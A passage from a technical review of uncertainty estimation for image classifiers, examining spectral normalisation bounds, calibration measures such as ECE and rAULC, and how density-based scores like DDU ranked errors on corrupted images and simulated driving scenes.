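where c is the chosen limit. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. DDU runs only one such step per training update, which keeps the cost low. Once training ends the weights are fixed, so the method adds nothing to the cost of a prediction.

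On its own, spectral normalisation limits only stretching. Suppose W has singular values of 6 and 0.5 and the limit is 3. The rule halves the whole matrix, so the values become 3 and 0.25, and the direction that W shrank by a factor of 2 now shrinks by a factor of 4. Any protection against collapse has to come from the residual connections, which carry the input past the layer unchanged. This is consistent with the tiny gain for VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

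Reversible networks are a third option. They can guarantee both sides of the constraint, but they can't reduce the size of the image between layers, and van Amersfoort and colleagues note that they need considerably more memory and can be hard to train.

### The bound for residual networks

Suppose that the branch g in a residual block, f(x) = x + g(x), has a Lipschitz constant a, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of a. For two inputs x and y,

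f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second bracket has a length of at most a‖x − y‖. At worst it points in exactly the opposite direction to the first and cancels part of it, and at most it adds to the first in full. Therefore

(1 − a)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − y‖.

If a is below 1, the branch can't cancel the whole difference between two inputs, so the block keeps different inputs apart. The limits multiply across L such blocks in a row, so the network scales every distance by a factor between (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L. Liu and colleagues use this result to justify spectral normalisation in SNGP.

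The guarantee becomes very weak in a deep network. With a = 0.9 and 16 blocks, the lower limit is 0.1¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁶, and the upper limit is 1.9¹⁶, or about 28,800. A network could satisfy the inequality even if it mapped two images 20 units apart to features 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ units apart, which is collapse in practice.

A smaller a narrows the range. With a = 0.1, sixteen blocks can scale distances by a factor between 0.19 and 4.6. But each block can then change its input only slightly, and Liu and colleagues warn that an overly strict limit pushes the network towards the identity mapping and hurts its ability to generalise. The two ends of the range are worst cases, reached only if every block shrinks, or every block stretches, the same difference as much as possible. A trained network may preserve distances far better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

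### Where implementations depart from the theory

The methods in use don't meet the conditions of the bound, partly because their limits are too high. Mukhoti and colleagues set DDU's limit to 3 using cross-validation. Liu and colleagues treat SNGP's limit as a setting to tune on validation data. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work on distance awareness, including SNGP and DDU, typically used limits between 3 and 6.

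With a limit of 1 or more, a block can erase its input. The branch g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and x + g(x) is then zero for every input. The limit also applies to each layer separately, so a branch containing two convolutions, each with a limit of 3, could stretch distances by a factor of 9. Training won't necessarily produce such branches, but the constraint allows them.

DDU and DUE compute singular values exactly for 1 × 1 convolutions, but for larger convolutions they use an estimate that can be too low. If the true value is 4 and the estimate is 3, a limit of 3 leaves the layer unchanged.

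Batch normalisation adds to the problem because it can stretch distances considerably in channels with a small variance. It multiplies each channel of a layer's output by γ/√Var, where γ is a learned factor and Var is the channel's variance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 for these layers in trained residual networks, and 95% of the channels had constants above 1. SNGP and DDU normalise only the convolutions, while DUE also limits batch normalisation.

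Downsampling creates the most serious gap in the guarantee. Image classifiers reduce the resolution of their input step by step, and Smith and colleagues prove that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. A Wide-ResNet maps 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the features. Many such steps, each in a suitable direction, can lead a fixed distance from the original image while changing its features by an arbitrarily small amount. The lower limit for the whole network is therefore zero, whatever the limit on each layer.

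Mukhoti and colleagues cite this paper to support the claim that spectral normalisation leads to a bi-Lipschitz network, but its theorem shows the opposite for the networks they used. Liu and colleagues accept the result in the journal version of their paper. They call strict distance preservation impossible and probably undesirable, and aim for approximate preservation instead.

The theorem covers every possible array of pixel values, most of which look like random noise. It does not establish whether networks preserve distances between the images they receive in practice.

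### What residual networks may preserve anyway

Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why these networks work well in practice, based on the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the image, such as its overall layout, and high frequencies to fine detail. Downsampling is equivalent to applying an ordinary operation to the full image and then dropping pixels, for example every second row and column. Dropping pixels turns a fine checkerboard into a uniform patch but preserves a gradual change from a bright sky to a dark road. If the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences, downsampling won't remove them.

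They prove that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances to some extent if its branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and low frequencies dominate the difference between the two inputs. The result extends to a whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the differences between feature maps at the intermediate layers, which they could not prove.

Their experiments tested both the condition and the conclusion. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, low frequencies dominated 86% of the input images but only 18% to 54% of the feature maps, depending on the layer and the setting. The conclusion held much more often, in every case tested with limits below 1 and in 85% to 100% of cases with limits of 3 to 9.

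However, the conclusion held about as often in networks without spectral normalisation, in 86% of cases for one block and in all cases for the other three. The experiment supports the idea that residual networks tend to preserve low-frequency distances, but not that spectral normalisation causes this. The images also came from the datasets the networks had trained on, so the results don't show that a shifted image stays apart from familiar ones.

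Smith and colleagues then deliberately searched for failures. They started from a real image and took random steps, removing from each step the part that would change the distance in feature space. The resulting images differed substantially in their pixels but had almost the same features, even when the steps were limited to low-frequency changes. Adding a filter after every block to remove high frequencies stopped the low-frequency failures but greatly reduced accuracy. So feature collapse appears to be rare between ordinary images from these datasets, but the usual regularisation doesn't rule it out.

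The low-frequency result also helps little with common corruptions. Slight blur removes fine detail, so a sharp image and its blurred copy differ mainly in high frequencies, to which the result doesn't apply. A uniform increase in brightness changes only the lowest frequency. The result therefore covers brightness changes, which may be harmless, better than blur, which can hide the detail a classifier needs.

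### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

The same mismatch would remain in a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly. The usual pixel distance, L2, is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixel values. If a small colour photograph of a cat has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, brightening it by 0.1 everywhere produces an image at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, although the cat is as easy to recognise as before. A blur that changes a tenth of the values by 0.2 each produces an image at a distance of only about 3.5, even if it removes the ears and whiskers that distinguish the cat from a dog.

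A network with K_L = K_U = 1 would reproduce these distances exactly in its features. If no other training image lay closer to either copy, the copy with the harmless change would be farther from the training data than the copy with the damaging one. The training set may contain other bright photographs, which would bring the harmlessly changed copy closer. But preserving pixel distance gives no reason to expect that the images a network gets wrong will be the ones farthest from the training data.

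Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of distance awareness requires a metric that reflects differences in meaning, whereas spectral normalisation acts on surface distances such as those between pixels. They argue that limits on surface distance still imply looser limits on meaningful distance. If pixel distance overstates the difference in meaning by up to a factor of 10 for some pairs and understates it by up to 10 for others, the ratio between the upper and lower limits grows by a factor of 100. Such limits can rule out complete collapse, but they place almost no constraint on the order of the distances, which must be right for an uncertainty score to work.

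Data augmentation addresses the metric more directly, by training the network on altered copies of images that keep their original labels. This teaches it to ignore changes such as small rotations, even when they alter many pixels. Liu and colleagues tried AugMix, which combines several such alterations, with SNGP's output layer. Without spectral normalisation, AugMix raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978, a gain of more than twice the variation between runs. Adding spectral normalisation gave 0.976, a drop well within that variation. These results suggest that a network can become better at detecting foreign images while learning to ignore some pixel distances.

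### Formal definitions and measurements

The meaning of "distance from the training data" also varies. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance from an input to the training data. This average can be misleading when the data form clusters. If half of the training points lie at −10 on a line and half at 10, the average distance to the training data is 10 from the empty midpoint and from each cluster. A score could therefore satisfy the definition and still assign the midpoint the same uncertainty as a training point.

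Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, use the distance to the nearest training point instead, or to the nearest of a selected set of them. Under their definition, uncertainty u(x) must rise as that distance grows. They also measure how often this happens. For a test point x whose nearest selected training point is τ, they check whether

∇u(x)ᵀ(x − τ) ≥ 0,

which means that uncertainty does not fall as x moves directly away from τ. Their measure, sampled distance-awareness, is the share of test points that pass.

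Researchers have applied distance-awareness to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace ordinary weights with splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. An earlier method, DAREK, calculates error bounds for these networks from the distance to the knots, but it treats each input coordinate separately. If the selected training points are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), DAREK also gives zero interpolation error at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. With m selected points in n dimensions, this error can be zero at mⁿ locations, only m of which are selected training points. A correction raised sampled distance-awareness from about 85% to between 98% and 99% on a two-dimensional test and a 100-dimensional face dataset.

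This failure occurred in a method designed to be distance-aware, which is a reason to measure distance awareness rather than infer it from a method's design. However, the measure checks only the direction in which uncertainty changes near each test point. It also uses Euclidean distance between inputs, so the objection to pixel distance applies when the inputs are photographs.

The same researchers had earlier extended DAREK to networks that combine spectrally normalised dense layers with splines. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) tested these networks on regression and control problems. Neither paper's guarantees cover convolutional image classifiers like those used with DDU.

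The bounds relate distance to error by assuming a known limit on how fast the function that the network has to learn can change. If the function's value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and the nearest training point is 3 units away, the true value differs from the one at that point by at most 6. A class label has no such limit, because it can switch from "cat" to "dog" over an arbitrarily small step across a boundary.

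## What calibration means for a score that is not a probability

Distance from the training data doesn't determine whether a classifier is right, so researchers have to test an uncertainty score against actual predictions. They have used such tests to answer three different questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Probability calibration: does the stated confidence match the accuracy? Of the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct.
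- Misclassification detection: do wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones?
- OOD detection: do foreign inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones?

Only OOD detection can be tested without the classifier's predictions, because the tester just needs to know which collection each image came from. If someone kept DDU's hidden features and density model but replaced its output layer with one that guessed classes at random, DDU's AUROC for detecting house numbers would stay the same. The other two tests require both a prediction and a correct label for every image.

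A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on another. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score was the best at telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones but by far the worst at ranking the classifier's errors on clean images. Its advantage at detecting corruption came partly from tuning on corruptions of the same severity, since it disappeared at the next severity level up.

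### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is the highest of its class probabilities. It is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar ones into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these bins:

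ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|, with the sum running over all bins b.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in the bin, N is the total number, acc_b is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075.

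ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that grade other models' answers, warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased. One reason is that opposite errors cancel within a bin. For example, a bin might contain 50 predictions with 62% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 50 with 78% confidence, of which 60% are correct. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although the network was right more often when it was less confident.

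A network can also reach an ECE of zero without providing any information. If there are ten equally common classes and the network gives each a probability of 10% for every image, its confidence is 10% and so is its accuracy. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. This is the average over all predictions of

Σ (p(c) − y(c))², with the sum running over all classes c,

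where y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The uninformative network has a Brier score of 0.90. A network that gives 90% to one class, divides the rest equally and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.19.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce ECE without retraining the network. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature:

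p = softmax(logits/T).

The developer chooses the temperature T that minimizes the average of −log p(correct class) on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 4 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first class's probability from 98% to 88%.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also preserves the order of predictions by confidence, because dividing the logits by T scales every gap between them by the same factor. With more classes the order can change, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet, temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE while confidence separated errors from correct predictions about as well as before.

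### Why a density has no calibration error

DDU's epistemic score is a log-density, such as −500, not a probability of being right, so it can't be compared with the share of predictions that are right. Its size is also partly arbitrary. A developer could multiply all 640 hidden features by 10, divide the output layer's weights by 10, and fit the Gaussians again. The classifier would make the same predictions with the same confidence, but every log-density would fall by 640 × log 10, or about 1,474. A score of −500 would become −1,974, and the order of the inputs would stay the same.

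To compute an ECE, the developer must first map the density to a probability that the prediction is correct, for example by fitting a curve to labelled predictions. The ECE then describes the density and the curve together, and it can be low even if the density is useless. If a network is right on 96% of familiar images and its density is unrelated to its errors, the fitted curve will be roughly flat at 96%, and the ECE on familiar images will be close to zero.

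DDU's Gaussians do provide one kind of probability. Bayes' rule turns them into class probabilities, q(y|z) = q(z|y) q(y)/q(z), and these have an ECE like any others. But Mukhoti and colleagues warn that they will generally be poorly calibrated. The log-likelihood of a labelled example splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z).

Good class probabilities require a high log q(y|z), and a good density model requires a high log q(z). A model with one Gaussian per class may be unable to achieve both. In an artificial example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the fitted Gaussians assigned an ambiguous point to one class with no uncertainty. This can easily happen with hundreds of features, because even log-densities of −500 and −520 leave the second class almost no probability. DDU therefore takes its class probabilities from the softmax layer.

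The calibration error published for DDU also comes from the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues report an ECE of 0.85% for DDU on CIFAR-10, the same as for an ordinary softmax network, compared with 1.55% for DUQ and 1.8% for SNGP. They computed DDU's figure from its softmax probabilities after temperature scaling, which neither uses nor changes the density. Gillis and Trappenberg based their calibration grade on the same paper, so the grade is not evidence that feature density is calibrated.

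### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Postels and colleagues could not use ECE to compare deterministic methods because most of them, apart from SNGP, don't output probabilities. They measured misclassification detection instead, which requires only an order. One of their two measures is AUROC, with wrong predictions in the role that foreign images play in OOD detection. If u is the uncertainty score and the test set contains n_w wrong and n_r right predictions, then

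AUROC = (1/(n_w · n_r)) · (number of pairs with u(wrong) > u(right)),

where a pair consists of one wrong and one right prediction and a tie counts as half. A score unrelated to the errors gets about 0.5.

Their other measure starts from the lift curve. Sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain, and let F(k) be the accuracy of the first k. The lift is F(k) divided by the accuracy A of all N predictions. The area under the lift curve (AULC) is the average lift minus 1:

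AULC = −1 + (1/N) Σ F(k)/A, with the sum running over k from 1 to N.

If the order is random, the expected accuracy of the first k predictions is A for every k, so the expected area is zero.

Suppose a network makes five predictions and gets three right, so A is 0.6. If all the right predictions come first, the values of F are 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.6. Their average is 0.87, which is 1.45 times A, so the lift area is 0.45, the highest value that any order of these five predictions can give.

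The best possible area depends on the classifier's accuracy. With four right predictions out of five it would be only 0.20. Postels and colleagues therefore divide by it to get the relative area under the lift curve:

rAULC = AULC / (AULC of the perfect order).

A perfect order has an rAULC of 1. The table shows the results for three orders of the same five predictions.

| From least to most uncertain | F(1) to F(5) | AUROC | Lift area | rAULC |
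|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.36 |

The last two orders have the same AUROC because each ranks three of the six pairs correctly. But rAULC penalizes confident errors more, because an error in first place lowers all five values of F, while one in last place lowers only F(5). This suits a system that acts on its most confident predictions. A negative rAULC means the order is worse than random, and the value can fall below −1. If both wrong predictions came first, it would be −1.16.

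### What the ranking measures leave out

For their main results, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with corrupted images of every severity before computing AUROC and rAULC. A score can therefore improve on both measures just by detecting the corruption. For example, suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, but only 50 of 100 corrupted ones. A score of 0 for every clean image and 1 for every corrupted one doesn't separate correct predictions from errors within either group, but its AUROC for misclassification is 0.74 because most of the errors are on corrupted images. Pooling should therefore help density scores, provided density falls as the corruption gets worse. Postels and colleagues also computed both measures separately for each severity, which removes this advantage.

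Both measures also depend on which errors the classifier makes, and some classifiers make errors that are easier to detect. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, PostNet's score separated its errors from its correct predictions considerably better than an ordinary network's score did. But PostNet was also less accurate, and its advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A system can therefore have a high AUROC and still be worse overall. PostNet's lower accuracy may partly explain why it did poorly in the abstention test by Hofman and colleagues, which also rewards accuracy.

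### Whether ranking deserves the name "calibration"

Postels and colleagues call the ability to separate right from wrong predictions "a relaxation of calibrated probabilities", because it doesn't depend on the absolute values of the scores. However, a score can rank predictions perfectly and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose the three right predictions in the example had confidences of 99%, 98% and 97%, and the two wrong ones had 96% and 95%. AUROC and rAULC would both be 1, but the mean confidence would be 97% and the accuracy 60%, so with all five predictions in one bin the ECE would be 0.37.

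"Relaxation" isn't quite accurate either, since it suggests that calibrated probabilities always rank errors well. The network that gives 10% to every class is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank its errors at all. But if a classifier is calibrated and its confidence varies, its more confident predictions are right more often, so its AUROC must be above 0.5, by an amount that depends on how much the confidence varies.

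Other researchers distinguish calibration from ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues use "calibration" only for probabilities and call the ranking task "correctness prediction". *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as a property of averages and treats the ability to identify which inputs the model gets wrong as a separate property.

Whether a user needs a ranking or a probability depends on the decision. A ranking is enough to send the most uncertain tenth of a batch of images to a person. A car needs a probability if it has to weigh the disadvantages of braking against the chance that its prediction is wrong. A fixed threshold also requires more than a good ranking. DDU sets its threshold from the densities of the training images, and if every image taken at dusk falls below it, the system will reject them all, no matter how well density ranks them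 against each other.

Postels and colleagues call an uncertainty score poorly calibrated when it does a bad job of ranking inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong. This is a more serious fault than a high ECE. A developer with labelled data can correct probabilities that are consistently too high by fitting a new mapping, but applying an increasing function to the density can't fix a bad ranking, because it leaves the inputs in the same order.

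### Calibration on familiar and on shifted data

A mapping fitted to familiar data may also stop working when the data change. The standard evidence comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, gave a low ECE under slight distortion, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew stronger. Ensembles of ten networks did better under strong distortion. The comparison left out methods that also model the input distribution, so it doesn't show how density scores behave.

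Newer networks complicate this finding. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Their ECE fell as corruption grew, because shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. A network that is 70% confident and 80% accurate on clean images has a gap of 10 points. If both figures drop to 65% on blurred images, the gap closes, but the network hasn't become better at recognising its mistakes.

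Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that caused this cancellation. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE at the highest level of corruption by 0.034. So the general lesson from Ovadia and colleagues still holds for these networks, although their ECE without temperature scaling no longer rises with the shift.

The latest results, on satellite images, are closer to the original finding. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 networks, most of them pretrained, kept their weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier on the features of each. Average ECE was below 0.04 on clean images. Under simulated cloud at the third of five levels, ECE exceeded 0.2 for all but one network, and mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. A temperature fitted on 400 clean images did not correct this. A developer also could not have used ECE on clean images to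 pick the best network in advance. The rank correlation between ECE on clean and cloudy images was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of networks kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. That figure is imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but the correlation also declined under blur and sensor noise.

Scores can be calibrated with shifted data in mind, but this often makes calibration worse on familiar data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of medical scanner or geographic region. For single networks, the most effective way to improve calibration under shift was to add a few texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, but on several datasets this worsened calibration on familiar images.

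These studies mostly measure ECE, which can change under a shift even when the score still ranks errors well. Mucsányi and colleagues found that nearly all methods ranked errors almost as well on the most strongly corrupted ImageNet images, where accuracy was below 25%, as on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the ranking got worse as accuracy fell.

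## Tests on corrupted images and changed driving conditions

Postels and colleagues say they were the first to test how well deterministic methods rank a network's errors under distribution shift. Researchers had previously tested these methods mostly on OOD detection. The new tests used two datasets of small photographs with artificial corruptions and two of street scenes in which a network labels every pixel.

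### The photographs

Postels and colleagues trained classifiers on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Including the clean images, there are 60,000 predictions to rank for each corruption. They averaged the AUROC for misclassification and the rAULC over the corruptions and five training runs.

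DDU and MIR used the negative log-density of the hidden features as their uncertainty score. SNGP used a measure of its logits that is high when no class has much support. MC dropout and the ensembles used their epistemic scores. Each ensemble contained ten networks instead of the usual five. The softmax entropy came from a separate network trained in the ordinary way.

Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by its loss on unshifted validation images. This set the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty to zero, so DUQ was tested without its protection against feature collapse. DDU's loss depends only on the classifier, so its settings were chosen without measuring the quality of its density model.

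### The street scenes

Cityscapes-C applies the same 15 corruptions to photographs taken from a car in real cities. CARLA-C changes the simulated world instead of the finished picture. Its 64,000 training frames come from four towns, with 32 drives per town and 500 frames per drive. In the shifted tests, the car repeated the same route past the same objects while only the sun or the weather changed, so any drop in accuracy must come from the changed conditions.

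The sun sank in five-degree steps from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the horizon, then in one-degree steps because the scene changes fastest near dusk. In a separate series, the rain grew heavier in four steps, which also brought more cloud, wetter ground and stronger reflections.

The standard measure of accuracy for this task is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the correct labelling assigns to that class, then averages over the classes. If a network finds 80 of 100 pedestrian pixels and wrongly labels 20 others "pedestrian", the pedestrian value is 80/120, or 0.67. On unshifted scenes, the ordinary network had an mIoU of 0.503 on Cityscapes and 0.422 on CARLA. DDU and MIR were within 0.014 of these values.

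Postels and colleagues adapted DDU and MIR to score individual pixels. They fitted one set of Gaussians to features from all positions in the training images, computed a density for each position on the network's coarse grid, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image. The network's class scores start on the same grid, so the coarse grid doesn't particularly disadvantage density.

For MIR, the paper reduces the 1,024 features at each position to the 32 directions in which the training features vary most. If a dusk scene changes the features only in the discarded directions, the density can't change. The paper doesn't make clear whether it applies the same reduction to DDU. It also gives inconsistent numbers of Gaussians, with 20 in the main text (one for each class) and ten for MIR in the appendix.

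### Results

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for misclassification, then the rAULC. Random order would give about 0.5 and 0.

| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 / 0.708 | 0.762 / 0.596 | 0.815 / 0.737 | 0.854 / 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 / 0.829 | 0.818 / 0.726 | 0.846 / 0.785 | 0.843 / 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 / 0.833 | 0.824 / 0.713 | 0.835 / 0.751 | 0.863 / 0.812 |
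| SNGP | 0.833 / 0.766 | 0.788 / 0.623 | 0.833 / 0.759 | 0.853 / 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.673 / 0.441 | 0.635 / 0.339 | 0.731 / 0.542 | 0.467 / −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.790 / 0.697 | 0.726 / 0.514 | 0.729 / 0.564 | 0.744 / 0.619 |

On CIFAR-10-C, DDU was much worse than softmax entropy at telling wrong predictions from right ones. In 1,000 random pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, DDU would assign higher uncertainty to the right prediction in about 327 pairs, compared with 218 for softmax entropy. DDU's accuracy on clean images was 88.4% and the ordinary network's was 88.2%, so a weaker classifier doesn't explain the gap. The gap on CIFAR-100-C was similar in size.

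The other density methods did better than DDU. On CIFAR-10-C, MIR, DCU and PostNet all had AUROCs between 0.784 and 0.794, slightly above softmax entropy, although their rAULCs were slightly below it. Density scores therefore don't always rank errors worse than softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100-C, however, all three had lower AUROCs than softmax entropy. PostNet's rAULC was slightly higher (0.603 compared with 0.596), but its classifier was nine percentage points less accurate. Postels and colleagues attribute PostNet's poor accuracy on CIFAR-100 to its need for very few hidden features, ten at most.

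The street-scene tests included only two density methods, DDU and MIR, because DCU needed too much computation and PostNet's training was too unstable. On Cityscapes-C, DDU and MIR had almost equal AUROCs, both more than 0.08 below that of softmax entropy.

DDU did worst on CARLA-C, where its AUROC was below 0.5 and its rAULC was slightly negative. Relying first on the pixels with the highest feature density would be slightly worse than choosing pixels at random. The published results don't give the variation between runs for this test, so it isn't clear whether DDU was worse than random or just no better. It was far behind softmax entropy, which scored 0.854.

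This result is surprising because pooling all lighting conditions should help a density score. If density fell steadily as the sun got lower and errors became more common, the AUROC would be above 0.5 even if density ranked the pixels within each scene at random. So either DDU's density didn't fall steadily as the sun got lower, or it ranked the pixels within scenes badly enough to cancel this advantage.

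### SNGP, ensembles and the softmax baseline

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only deterministic method that consistently outperformed softmax entropy. Their results support this on three of the four datasets. On CARLA-C, SNGP scored slightly below softmax entropy on both AUROC (0.853 compared with 0.854) and rAULC (0.813 compared with 0.818). Differences this small could easily come from chance, so the two methods are better described as tied on that dataset.

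The paper's claim that ensembles gave the best calibration on CARLA-C holds for AUROC but not for rAULC, on which softmax entropy did best of all six scores. MC dropout did worse than softmax entropy on both measures.

Softmax entropy therefore did about as well as any other score on the most realistic of the four shifts, although Postels and colleagues had expected it to do poorly. The scores cover every sun angle and every level of rain, so softmax entropy could do well overall and still fail badly at one extreme. That would be consistent with their picture of one scene at the lowest sun angle, below the horizon, where the ordinary network was confident about most of the mislabelled sky.

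The ensembles' strong results on the other datasets don't show that a purely epistemic score ranks errors well, either. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the epistemic and aleatoric scores of twelve methods that produce both. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for every method, including ensembles and MC dropout. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. An ensemble's epistemic score therefore overlaps heavily with the spread of each member's probabilities across classes, whereas a density score doesn't use class probabilities.

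### Did DDU work as intended?

There is serious reason to doubt the results for DDU, because Postels and colleagues' DDU network did poorly at detecting images unlike its training data, the task DDU was best known for. They report in their appendix that the network, trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, detected SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.663, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979. The network's failure to rank errors may therefore come from a faulty density model rather than a general weakness of density scores.

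The choice of network doesn't explain the difference, since Mukhoti and colleagues reached 0.948 with a ResNet-50 and 0.896 even with VGG-16. Postels and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 in their main text but a ResNet-18 in their appendix, so it isn't certain which one produced their results.

Hofman and colleagues provide an independent check with a ResNet-18. They also trained DDU on CIFAR-10, and their results are close to the original ones:

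| Test of DDU, trained on CIFAR-10 | Network | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as foreign images | AUROC, SVHN as foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.913 | 0.979 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.899 | 0.935, averaged over SVHN and three other collections |
| Postels and colleagues | ResNet-50 or ResNet-18 | 0.638 | 0.663 |

The average of 0.935 also means that DDU's AUROC for SVHN must have been at least 0.74, even if it detected the other three collections perfectly. Two research groups therefore got DDU to detect foreign images well, and the low figures from Postels and colleagues are the exception.

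Their classifiers were also unusually inaccurate. The DDU network classified 88.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 96% in the original work, so it made almost three times as many errors. The ordinary network was no better, so the shared training procedure is probably the cause. The published list of image alterations used in training includes horizontal flips and changes in brightness and contrast, but not random cropping, a common way to improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.

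The network's first layers are another possible cause. A ResNet designed for ImageNet reduces a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first residual block, which discards much of the image's detail. For CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues replaced the first layer and removed the early pooling step. Postels and colleagues don't mention any such change.

Several other differences affect DDU directly:

- Postels and colleagues gave every method 100 hidden features, whereas the Wide-ResNet in the original experiments had 640.
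- Their spectral-normalisation limit was 7, a much looser constraint than the original limit of 3.
- They gave all methods the same type of network and don't mention DDU's changes to the shortcut connections and activation function.
- They trained the Gaussian model for 100 epochs on 64 batches of images. The original method computes the means and covariances directly from the whole training set.
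- They used public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE, but their list of such methods doesn't include DDU.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Some may have been harmless, since a classifier for ten classes may not need 640 features, for example. But given these differences and the poor OOD results, the main table probably understates how well DDU can perform.

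This weakens two of the paper's claims in particular. The first is that distance-aware regularisation gives the worst calibration among density methods. DDU was the only density method tested that used this kind of regularisation, so the claim depends entirely on its results. The second is the striking result on CARLA-C. The appendix lists training settings on street scenes for the ordinary network, MC dropout, SNGP and MIR, but not for DDU, so it is hard to check what went wrong.

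### The evidence from other density methods

Good OOD detection doesn't guarantee a good ranking of errors, even if we set aside the faulty-looking DDU networks. After training on CIFAR-10, DCU detected SVHN almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, and its classifier was the most accurate in the test, at 94.5%. But its AUROC for ranking errors on CIFAR-10-C was 0.794, barely above softmax entropy (0.782) and well below SNGP (0.833). After training on CIFAR-100, DCU again detected SVHN very well (0.978) but ranked errors slightly worse than softmax entropy.

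Postels had helped to develop MIR, so its results are less likely to reflect a misunderstanding of the method. After training on CIFAR-10, MIR detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.916. But its AUROC for ranking errors was 0.036 to 0.110 lower than that of softmax entropy on CIFAR-100-C, Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C.

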